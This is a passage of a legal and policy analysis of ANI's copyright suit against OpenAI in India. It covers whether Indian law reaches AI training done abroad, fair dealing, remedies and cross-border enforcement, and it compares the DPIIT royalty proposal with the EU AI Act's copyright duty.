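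| Foreign law applied at home | The American part of *GEMA v. Suno* | The country where the training took place | The local court has power over the developer for acts abroad, and the developer copied the work in breach of the foreign law. If that law is American, the developer has to prove fair use. |
| Chain-of-events reasoning | Justice Bansal's provisional finding on ANI's training claim | The claimant's country | The copying began with access to the work from that country and continued with its transmission abroad. The claimant must also persuade the court that these steps and the storage abroad form one act that the local statute covers. |

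## What would the outcome mean for Indian publishers and AI companies?

If the territorial finding stands, any Indian newspaper, book publisher or record company could try to sue under Indian law when a developer copies its work on American servers. Most of those claims would probably fail as long as the fair dealing finding also stands, so for now the territorial finding is more useful to publishers as a threat than as a way to win damages.

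### Who could sue, and whom

Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act lets owners sue where they do business, so not all the claimants would come to Delhi. The Hindu could sue in Chennai, for example, and the record company Saregama in Kolkata. The Supreme Court narrowed this choice a little in *IPRS v. Sanjay Dalia* (2015), holding that owners can't sue in a distant city where they have a branch if the dispute arose where they have their head office. Judges in Chennai and Kolkata don't have to follow the Delhi High Court, so OpenAI might have to argue in several cities about whether Indian law covers training abroad, until the Supreme Court settles the question.

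Some foreign copyright owners could use the same rule. In 2014 a Division Bench in Delhi let World Wrestling Entertainment, an American company, rely on it because the company sold to Delhi customers through its website. A foreign newspaper with subscribers in Delhi might try the same, but would find it harder to show that a developer accessed its articles "from India".

The Federation of Indian Publishers represents houses such as Bloomsbury, Penguin Random House and Cambridge University Press. It wants OpenAI to stop using their books or pay for licences, and otherwise to delete the datasets, according to The Decoder's *Indian publishers join wave of copyright lawsuits against OpenAI*. The federation intervened in ANI's suit rather than filing its own, and the court let it argue only about the law, so Justice Bansal made no finding on whether OpenAI had copied any of its members' books.

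Record companies have similar concerns. China Daily (2025) reported that in February 2025 the Indian Music Industry, T-Series and Saregama asked the court to hear them on the "unauthorized use of sound recordings" in AI training. But ChatGPT's language models are trained mainly on text, so record companies have more reason to sue developers of music generators, such as Suno and Udio. Songwriters and music publishers have a stronger reason to sue over a language model, since it may have been trained on their lyrics.

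News companies are the most likely claimants. OpenAI tried to stop some of India's biggest media organisations, including those of the billionaires Gautam Adani and Mukesh Ambani, from joining ANI's case, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss bid by Indian media, publishing groups’ bid*. The court let their trade association intervene anyway. If these companies sued separately, they could present evidence about their own articles, which they could not do as interveners.

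The finding would also apply to Google, Meta, Anthropic and any other developer that collected pages from India. Copyright owners have already sued several AI developers in other countries. In New York, news publishers are suing Cohere, a Canadian developer, and Sony Music is suing Udio. In India, the actors Abhishek Bachchan and Aishwarya Rai Bachchan sued Google in Delhi in 2025, partly because YouTube videos misusing their likenesses could be used to train AI models. But they relied mainly on their rights over their names and images, and ANI's suit remains the leading Indian copyright case about training.

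### Which training data might fair dealing not protect?

A new claimant would have to persuade a judge to disagree with Justice Bansal on fair dealing, or show that its own case was different. Justice Bansal held that storing a work for training is reproduction even if the model never repeats it. The training claim therefore requires slightly less than the "concrete proof of copying or identifiable regurgitation" that Alay Razvi, a lawyer quoted by exchange4media, thinks publishers will need. Evidence about the model's answers matters to the training claim mainly because it could show that the copying was unfair.

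The clearest gap in the protection is computer code, which language models train on heavily, because section 52(1)(a) covers fair dealing with any work "not being a computer programme". Other clauses let someone who lawfully has a program copy it for limited purposes, such as making a backup or studying how it works, but they don't obviously cover collecting millions of programs to train a model. Many programmers publish code under licences that allow copying, often on conditions such as giving credit. A software company whose code had no such licence could be in a better position than ANI if Indian law applied to the copying.

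Pirated books are another risk. According to court orders in New York, OpenAI built two datasets from Library Genesis, a website that offers pirated books, and deleted them in 2022. If a book publisher traced its titles to Library Genesis, an Indian court would have to decide whether training on pirated copies is fair, a question Justice Bansal left open.

AZB & Partners similarly think a developer will have a better chance of relying on fair dealing if it has not circumvented paywalls or crawler blockers. They leave open whether the judge's broad reading of "research" will apply to the research exemption in India's data protection law. A dataset containing personal information could create liability under that law even if copying it was fair dealing.

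A different claimant might have better evidence of harm than ANI did. For example, a publisher of examination guides might be able to show that students had stopped buying its books and were using ChatGPT to practise the same questions. The judge could weigh this under the fairness test, though it wouldn't prove that the training caused the loss.

### What could an Indian court order?

Section 55 of the Copyright Act entitles a copyright owner who wins to an injunction, damages and an account of profits, meaning a share of what the infringer earned from the work. Unlike American law, it sets no fixed range of damages for each work, so an Indian publisher has to prove what it lost or what the infringer gained. That is difficult when its articles are a tiny part of a training set. ANI asked for far less in damages than it had wanted for a licence.

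An order to delete articles or stop using a model would worry OpenAI more. Section 58 treats infringing copies as the copyright owner's property and lets the owner recover them. ANI asked the court to make OpenAI delete ANI's works "held and stored in whatever form". OpenAI could presumably find and remove the stored articles. If the request also covers what the models learned from them, ANI would first need to show that a model was itself an infringing copy, and OpenAI might then have to retrain its models.

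In January 2025 OpenAI told the court that deleting training data would break its obligations under American law, and it repeated this argument before Justice Bansal (Delhi High Court judgment, para 258.1). It was defending several American lawsuits about how it trained its models. American courts require parties to keep evidence that may be relevant and can penalise them for destroying it.

OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence for the American cases is a good reason not to order immediate deletion, but not to let OpenAI keep using the data. An Indian court could tell OpenAI to remove ANI's articles from its training sets and keep one sealed copy for the American courts. The duty would also end some time after the American cases did, so a Delhi judge could postpone the deletion until then.

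### Would an American court enforce an Indian judgment?

The United States and India have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments, so state law would normally determine whether an American court enforced an Indian one. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and California has a statute under which its courts generally recognise final foreign judgments for money. The statute doesn't cover injunctions or deletion orders. ANI could ask a Californian court to enforce those out of comity, but the request would probably fail because the order would control what an American company did with servers in the United States.

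Even if the Indian court awarded damages, OpenAI could object that the judgment was repugnant to American public policy. The closest precedent is *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2022). A French court had ordered Alan Wofsy, a San Francisco publisher, to pay €2 million for reproducing photographs of Picasso's works. Wofsy argued that enforcing the order would violate American public policy because fair use would have protected him. The federal appeals court for California and other western states rejected the argument because it did not think his use was fair.

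ANI could cite *Wofsy* to show that a foreign copyright judgment can be enforced even if the country that issued it has no fair use defence. But OpenAI would have a stronger defence than Wofsy did, because two federal judges in California have held that training a language model was fair use. Wofsy's books had also been sold in France, while an award on ANI's training claim might be for copying done entirely in the United States. An American judge may well be reluctant to make OpenAI pay under Indian law for copying that American law allowed it to do at home.

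### What OpenAI has to lose in India

ANI might not need an American court if OpenAI had enough at stake in India. India had about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users by the first half of 2026, according to The New Publishing Standard. ThePrint ranks India as OpenAI's second-largest market by users, after the United States.

OpenAI's statement in January 2025 that it had no office in India is now out of date. In August 2025 it announced that it had set up an Indian legal entity and would open an office in New Delhi, and in February 2026 it said it would add offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru. It has also arranged with the Tata Group for 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in India, which could power tens of thousands of AI chips, and hopes to reach 1 gigawatt.

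OpenAI does not appear to publish its revenue from India, and the number of users is a poor guide to it because many Indians use the free version. In November 2025 the company also began offering a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheaper paid plan. India may matter to OpenAI more for future growth than for current revenue.

These connections give an Indian court some leverage. If OpenAI refused to pay damages, the court could seize money that Indian customers owed OpenAI. But the defendant is an American company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, so ANI couldn't automatically collect from a separate Indian subsidiary or seize a data centre that belonged to Tata. If OpenAI disobeyed an injunction, the court could fine it for contempt. In an extreme case, the court could order internet providers to block ChatGPT, as Delhi judges often do with pirate websites. That seems very unlikely, because Justice Bansal refused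 even a temporary order, partly because of the interests of ChatGPT's Indian users.

If OpenAI's defeat becomes final, it would probably settle with ANI and buy a licence, because ANI offered to sell one before it sued and OpenAI is investing too heavily in India to leave over a few million dollars. Other publishers would then ask for the same terms. The New Publishing Standard predicted before the ruling that a loss for OpenAI would make licensing talks "unavoidable".

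The Indian data centres could also weaken OpenAI's territorial defence in future cases if the company uses them to store or process training text. OpenAI could avoid this by using them only to run finished models, though publishers could then try the Munich argument about memorised works.

### What publishers would keep if OpenAI won

Reuters writes that a win for OpenAI could leave Indian publishers unable to challenge offshore training in Indian courts. They could still sue there over copies made in India and ChatGPT's answers to Indian users.

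A claim over ChatGPT's answers will need better evidence than ANI has produced so far. ANI told Justice Bansal that ChatGPT's quotations and summaries were diverting readers and advertising revenue from its website (para 257.1), but gave no figures. Reuters Institute research found that the traffic Google sends to publishers has fallen by 33% worldwide, as reported in The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure ChatGPT's effect on an Indian news site. A publisher would need its own records, ideally showing that readers stopped visiting when ChatGPT began to summarise its stories.

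Publishers can also block crawlers, as ANI could have done. To keep OpenAI from collecting its articles from subscribers' websites, ANI could require subscribers in their contracts to block AI crawlers. Some would object because they want to appear in ChatGPT's search results. But OpenAI uses different crawlers for training and for search, so a website can block the training crawler and still allow the search crawler.

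Even if a publisher can't sue over training, it can still sell a licence to material that OpenAI can't easily take from the open web, such as a paywalled archive or a fast feed of breaking news. Gopa Menon, of the company theblurr, told exchange4media after the July ruling that publishers' leverage "now comes from differentiation, not just ownership". This favours a large agency with correspondents across the country over a small newspaper that mostly covers the same events as its rivals.

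Smaller publishers might do better by negotiating together. In October 2026 The New York Times, The Economist and Agence France-Presse joined SPUR, a coalition against the unpaid use of publishers' content. The Straits Times reports that SPUR has more than 80 members in over 20 countries and is developing standards to track AI use and support licensing. Such standards could help publishers prove which content a developer used, but wouldn't on their own force the developer to pay.

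### Could Indian publishers sue in the United States?

If OpenAI made the copies in the United States, Indian publishers could instead sue there under American copyright law. American law protects Indian articles without registration, but registration affects who can sue and how much they can recover.

The owner of a "United States work" generally has to register it with the US Copyright Office before suing for infringement, but the owner of a foreign work doesn't. An article first printed in an Indian newspaper is clearly foreign. An article posted on a website becomes available in both countries at once, and American judges have disagreed about whether that counts as publication in the United States. Even if it does, the article may be foreign, because a work published simultaneously in the United States and another treaty country counts as American only if the other country protects it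 for at least as long, and India's copyright term is usually shorter. A cautious publisher would still register before suing.

Registration matters more for damages. A court can award statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof of what the owner lost. To claim them, even a foreign owner must normally have registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publishing it. An Indian publisher that never registered its articles would have to prove its actual loss or OpenAI's profits from them, and might struggle to find a lawyer willing to take the case for a share of the winnings.

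Anthropic's 2025 settlement with American authors, who had sued over pirated books, shows how much an owner can lose by not registering a work in the United States. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, but only for books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Indian novelists whose books were in the same pirate library but not registered there got nothing. Since 2024 the office has let news websites register a month's updates in one application, so Indian publishers can now protect future articles fairly cheaply, but they can't do the same for articles OpenAI has already used.

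They may also be running out of time to sue in the United States. American law allows three years, and many courts count from when the owner discovered, or should have discovered, the infringement. ANI offered OpenAI a licence in October 2024, so it would be risky to wait beyond October 2027, and the Delhi trial could easily last longer than that.

### Where American law stands on fair use

American judges disagree on whether AI training is fair use. In February 2025 a Delaware judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a competing legal search tool. Unlike ChatGPT, Ross's tool did not generate text.

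In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for developers of language models, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Justice Bansal quoted both decisions to support his view that ChatGPT uses articles for a different purpose from ANI's. But *Kadrey* was less favourable to developers than his quotations suggest. Judge Vince Chhabria thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, because models can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. Meta won because the plaintiffs presented hardly any evidence of this. An Indian publisher that could prove such harm might succeed.

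The most relevant American cases for ANI are the suits by more than a dozen news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, which a court in New York is handling together. Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits against OpenAI* describes them as covering both training and answers based on retrieval. A ruling for those publishers would make an American suit much more attractive to Indian publishers. If OpenAI won on training, an Indian publisher might have no claim over the same copying under either country's law.

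American judges may soon have to decide more of these questions. In early September 2026, Jason Kint, who runs the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, was reading summary judgment motions, in which both sides ask a judge to decide without a trial. Kint argues in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it* (2026) that the benefits of AI do not excuse how developers obtained their material. Justice Bansal was more receptive to the public-benefit argument, so publishers might get a more sympathetic hearing in New York than in Delhi.

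An American court may also let a publisher sue over summaries. In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, which ANI cited in Delhi (para 57.9), a New York judge refused to dismiss a claim that summaries substituting for the original articles infringed copyright. The decision shows only that such a claim can proceed. Justice Bansal was harder to persuade than the New York judge that ChatGPT's snippets could replace ANI's reports.

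Record companies could also claim that a developer circumvented YouTube's protection against downloading. In April 2026 a New York judge let Sony proceed with such a claim against Udio, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026). American courts generally don't require copyright registration for this kind of claim, so an Indian label with thousands of songs on YouTube might find it easier to bring than an ordinary infringement claim, if it could show that a developer had downloaded its recordings that way.

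### Developers who train in India

OpenAI's territorial argument would not help a company that trains in India. Sarvam AI, for instance, trained its language models in Indian data centres, using chips that the Indian government subsidises. Indian law applies to any copies Sarvam makes there, so the company would depend on fair dealing even if OpenAI wins on territory.

The territorial finding makes little difference as long as the fair dealing finding stands. If the Division Bench reversed both, Sarvam would need licences for Indian articles, while OpenAI might need none if American fair use protected its training. Both could still sell chatbots to the same customers in Delhi.

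Flux Labs AI, the start-up that intervened on OpenAI's side, has warned that compulsory licensing would particularly disadvantage smaller developers, according to Mondaq's *India's First GenAI Litigation and the Case for a Statutory Licensing Model*. Smaller developers would also be at a disadvantage if losing the fair dealing defence forced them to negotiate with each publisher, because OpenAI can afford lawyers and licences that a start-up cannot. Flux Labs and OpenAI therefore share an interest in a broad fair dealing defence, but not in OpenAI's argument about territory.

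An Indian developer could respond by training abroad. Singapore's copyright law lets even businesses copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them. A Bengaluru company could rent computers there, train its model and offer it in India, though a publisher might argue that the company's directors had authorised the copying from India. Moving would be harder for a company that relied on subsidised chips in India. If the bench ruled this way on both issues, some Indian developers would probably move their training, and the government would probably come under pressure to change the law. Neither would necessarily happen if the fair dealing finding survives.

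Upholding the territorial finding would reduce this disadvantage, because foreign and Indian developers would be subject to the same law when they train on the same articles. That is the best policy argument for Justice Bansal's approach, and it appeals to Indian developers as well as publishers. Competition still wouldn't be completely equal, because a foreign developer with no business in India would have little to fear from an Indian judgment.

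## Could new legislation cover models trained abroad?

Parliament could make the place of training matter much less by regulating the sale of AI models in India instead of the copying done to train them. Since January 2021, toys sold in India have had to meet Indian safety standards wherever they are made, and people don't take this to mean that Indian law governs foreign factories. In December 2025, a government committee proposed a royalty that could work in a similar way for AI. The European Union's AI Act already places a copyright duty on companies that offer models in the EU.

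### India's proposed compulsory licence

The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) set up the committee in April 2025. Its members included Adarsh Ramanujan, one of the two amici in ANI's case. The committee's first working paper, DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), recommends adding a mandatory blanket licence to the Copyright Act. Developers could train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access, such as a free web page or an archive they had paid to read. Copyright owners could not refuse, but they would have a right to royalties, which would reach them in four steps:

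1. A committee appointed by the government sets a royalty rate and reviews it every three years. The courts can review the rate too.
2. Each year, the developer pays that percentage of its gross global revenue from the AI system, excluding taxes. It owes nothing until the system earns money.
3. A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, collects the royalties and passes them to its member organisations, one for each class of work.
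4. Those organisations pay the copyright owners who have registered their works, including owners who are not members.

The paper does not propose a rate, but it cites as a precedent a case in which radio stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue. The committee chose a flat percentage because it thought nobody could reliably measure how much each work contributes to a model. A flat percentage would also help ANI, which has not been able to show which of its articles OpenAI used.

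The royalty would be retroactive, so a company already earning money from a model trained on copyrighted works would have to pay. But the requirement of lawful access would apply only to future training. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at Jindal Global Law School objects in its *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* that this could excuse developers who trained on pirated books. The committee wanted to leave past conduct to the courts under existing law, but the centre replies that a court could hardly find infringement if Parliament had retroactively licensed the copying. That seems right, and Parliament could fix the problem by limiting the retroactive licence to works the developer had accessed lawfully.

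### Does the judge's view of licensing costs count against it?

Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* contrasts the committee's proposal with Justice Bansal's remark that needing licences from many sources would make a language model "economically unviable". The committee and the judge disagree about whether developers should pay, but they largely agree about the problem he described. The committee rejected a system of individual licences because the internet probably contains works by about a billion copyright owners, and nobody could negotiate with all of them. It proposed a single licence instead, paid for through a single body. The judge's remark is therefore an argument against making developers bargain with each publisher, and gives little indication of whether they could afford a royalty of, say, 1%.

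His finding on fair dealing is a bigger problem for the proposal. If the Act already permits training, developers have no reason to pay for the licence. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation raised this before the ruling, saying Parliament would have to either restrict the royalty to training that is not fair dealing or require developers to pay even if they have a fair dealing defence. If the July finding survives, the first option would raise very little money, so a useful amendment would have to override section 52 for AI training.

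### Would foreign developers have to pay?

The working paper's sections on the licence and the royalty do not specify where the training must take place. The committee probably had foreign developers in mind, because it based the royalty on global revenue and wanted to collect from AI systems that were already making a lot of money. Its examples of notable AI tools include ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney.

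The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation thinks the licence would not cover models trained abroad. It argues that the Copyright Act applies only in India, so a developer that does all its copying abroad doesn't need an Indian licence, even if it later sells the model to Indians. The Centre therefore expects developers to keep their training out of India.

This is a good objection to a licence that Parliament simply adds to the present Act. A licence permits something that would otherwise be unlawful, and the Act probably does not prohibit copying in Virginia. But Parliament could instead require anyone who sells a generative AI service in India to pay the royalty if the model was trained on works that India protects, wherever the training took place. The payment would then be a condition of selling the service, and a court would not have to decide where a crawler saved ANI's articles.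 Selling the service in India is enough of a connection to the country for Parliament to pass such a law.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American technology trade group, warns that under the proposal, building a data centre in India could make a company liable for royalties on its worldwide revenue (comments summarised in CCIA, 2026). It asks India to avoid any rule that applies extraterritorially. Another critic fears that foreign developers will escape the royalty by staying out of India. A bill would need to specify what connection with India makes a developer liable.

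### Dissent and delay

The committee's members from Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry, dissented. They wanted an exception for text and data mining that would let developers train for free, even for commercial purposes, on material they had accessed lawfully. Copyright owners could opt out through a machine-readable notice for pages on the open web and through contract terms for everything else.

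The other members thought an opt-out would mainly help large companies. A folk singer may not know the option exists, and could not easily find out whether a developer had respected it. They also doubted that an opt-out would work once other people had copied a work and removed the notice. ANI has a similar problem with copies of its work on subscribers' websites. Copyright owners had told the committee that they wanted voluntary licences, which would let them refuse permission or set their own price.

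The public had until 6 February 2026 to comment, according to Mondaq. A second working paper, on who owns AI-generated works and who is liable for infringing outputs, was due that month. In October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that it was still not ready. The government was expected to take an amendment to Parliament only after that paper, so a new law does not look close. The July ruling has probably also made agreement harder, because developers now have less reason to accept a royalty in exchange for legal certainty.

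### How the EU's AI Act deals with training abroad

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under a 2019 directive. For text and data mining, that directive lets people copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. Article 2 extends the AI Act to providers outside the EU who place models on the EU market.

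Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, says that any provider placing a model on the EU market should comply "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. Neither article explicitly says that the policy must cover copying outside the EU. The recital's stated aim is to prevent anyone from gaining an advantage in the EU by training under lower copyright standards elsewhere. Justice Bansal had much the same concern.

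A recital helps courts interpret a law but is not binding. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a law's preamble cannot justify departing from its provisions. An American developer could therefore argue that EU copyright law does not govern copying in Texas, so a policy for complying with that law need not mention such copying. That reading would leave Article 53(1)(c) with little effect, because companies train many of the largest models outside the EU and Article 2 expressly includes foreign providers. The recital's reading seems more likely to prevail, but the court has not yet ruled on it.

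According to recital 97 of the Act, a company can place a model on the market by offering online access to it, as well as by letting people download it. The Act therefore avoids the gap for remote services that *Getty* exposed in the British import rule.

The European Commission enforces Article 53(1)(c), which does not make copying in Texas an infringement of EU copyright or entitle publishers to damages. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to withdraw a model from the market. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under Article 53 yet. OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, whose copyright chapter commits it to obeying robots.txt files and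 not circumventing paywalls.

Britain has not decided how to regulate AI training on copyrighted works. On 13 October 2026, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, wrote to the minister responsible for the creative industries. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she notes that in March the government stopped favouring a rule that would let developers train on copyrighted works unless owners opt out, and that it has yet to say what regulatory action it will take. None of her six questions is about models trained overseas.

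### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose an American company crawls the web from Virginia in 2027 and saves ANI's report of a cricket match. It trains a model in Virginia and sells subscriptions to Indians. It earns $10 billion a year from the model, including $300 million from India.

Under present Indian law, ANI would have to sue, and the company would owe nothing unless the territorial finding were upheld and the fair dealing finding overturned.

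If Parliament adopted the DPIIT proposal and made it cover foreign training and override fair dealing, the company would owe a royalty every year. At an illustrative rate of 2%, it would pay $200 million. ANI could claim a share after registering its articles, without proving that the company had used the cricket report. But ANI could not keep its articles out of the model, and it would have to split the money with a huge number of other copyright owners.

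Under an EU-style duty, the company would need a copyright policy before it could sell the model in India. If ANI had put a machine-readable opt-out on its site, the company would have to leave the report out of the training data or buy a licence from ANI. If ANI had not opted out, it would get nothing. If the company ignored the opt-out, a regulator could fine it, but ANI would not receive the money.

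India could not just copy Article 53(1)(c), because the article depends on an opt-out that exists elsewhere in EU law. If Indian law treats training as fair dealing, a policy of complying with Indian copyright law would require very little. Parliament would first have to create a right to opt out, perhaps like the one Nasscom suggested in its dissent.

### Cost, trade and enforcement

In the example, the royalty of $200 million is two-thirds of what the company earns in India, so it might well decide to leave. If twenty countries each charged 2% of global revenue, the company would pay 40% of its revenue in royalties. Takshashila (2026), a submission by an Indian policy institute, predicts that some developers will leave the Indian market and that start-ups hoping to sell worldwide will move to places such as Singapore or the United States.

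Charging the royalty on Indian revenue instead would answer most of this objection. The company would pay $6 million, and twenty countries could do the same without charging twice for the same sale. A start-up could not avoid the royalty by moving to Singapore unless it also gave up its Indian customers. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology asked for a minimum revenue threshold, but the committee rejected the request, reasoning that a start-up with low revenue would pay little anyway. But a company can have revenue and still lose money, so a threshold might be worth having.

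Users would probably end up paying for the royalties, since a study for the European Parliament (2025) concludes that end users bear most of the cost of copyright royalties. The study still supports paying creators, because it found evidence that they produce less after learning that developers have trained AI on their works. The DPIIT committee quotes its recommendation to set the lowest royalty that would keep up the supply of new work. That is a sensible aim for a rate-setting committee, though the figure would be hard to work out.

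Trade law is a more difficult constraint. Unlike Indian toy standards, which concern the toy itself, a copyright condition would concern how a developer made its model, and countries have long argued about such rules. In the 1990s India was one of four countries that challenged an American ban on importing shrimp caught without devices to protect turtles. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled in 1998 that the United States had applied the ban in a discriminatory way, but in 2001 they accepted a revised version. The dispute was about goods, and different rules cover services such as ChatGPT, but it suggests that a condition on how foreigners make something can survive a challenge if the country applies it even-handedly.

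CCIA compares the royalty to a digital services tax that falls mainly on American companies. India could reply that Sarvam AI would pay the same percentage as OpenAI, but that reply would be weaker if India adopted a threshold that exempted nearly every Indian developer. India may care more about American tariffs than about a ruling from the World Trade Organization. In 2021 the American government found that India's 2% levy on foreign online businesses discriminated against American companies, and India abolished the levy in 2024.

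The DPIIT proposal could also conflict with the Berne Convention, which bars countries from requiring foreign authors to complete any formality to enjoy their rights. Under the proposal, authors would have to register their works before receiving royalties. India could argue that registration only serves to identify whom the collecting body should pay. But an American novelist who had never heard of the Indian database would lose her royalty as well as her right to refuse, and could reasonably complain.

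Enforcement should be easier under new legislation than in a lawsuit like ANI's. A regulator could stop a company from selling in India, so it would not depend on an American court to enforce an Indian judgment. A flat royalty would also require little evidence about training, since hardly any developer of a large language model could plausibly claim to have used no copyrighted text. The regulator would mainly have to check revenue. Checking whether a developer has respected an opt-out is harder, though a publisher could use its server logs to show that a crawler had ignored one, wherever the crawler was.

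Neither approach deals well with a developer that has no business in India and lets anyone download its model for free. The DPIIT royalty would collect nothing because the developer has no revenue. Article 53(1)(c) does apply to free and open-source models, but a fine has little effect on a company with no assets or customers in the country that imposes it. If an Indian start-up built a paid chatbot on such a model, it might not owe the royalty either, because the working paper charges the "AI Developer", which may not include a company that did none of the training. Parliament could make the chatbot's seller pay, but the seller might not know what the model was trained on.
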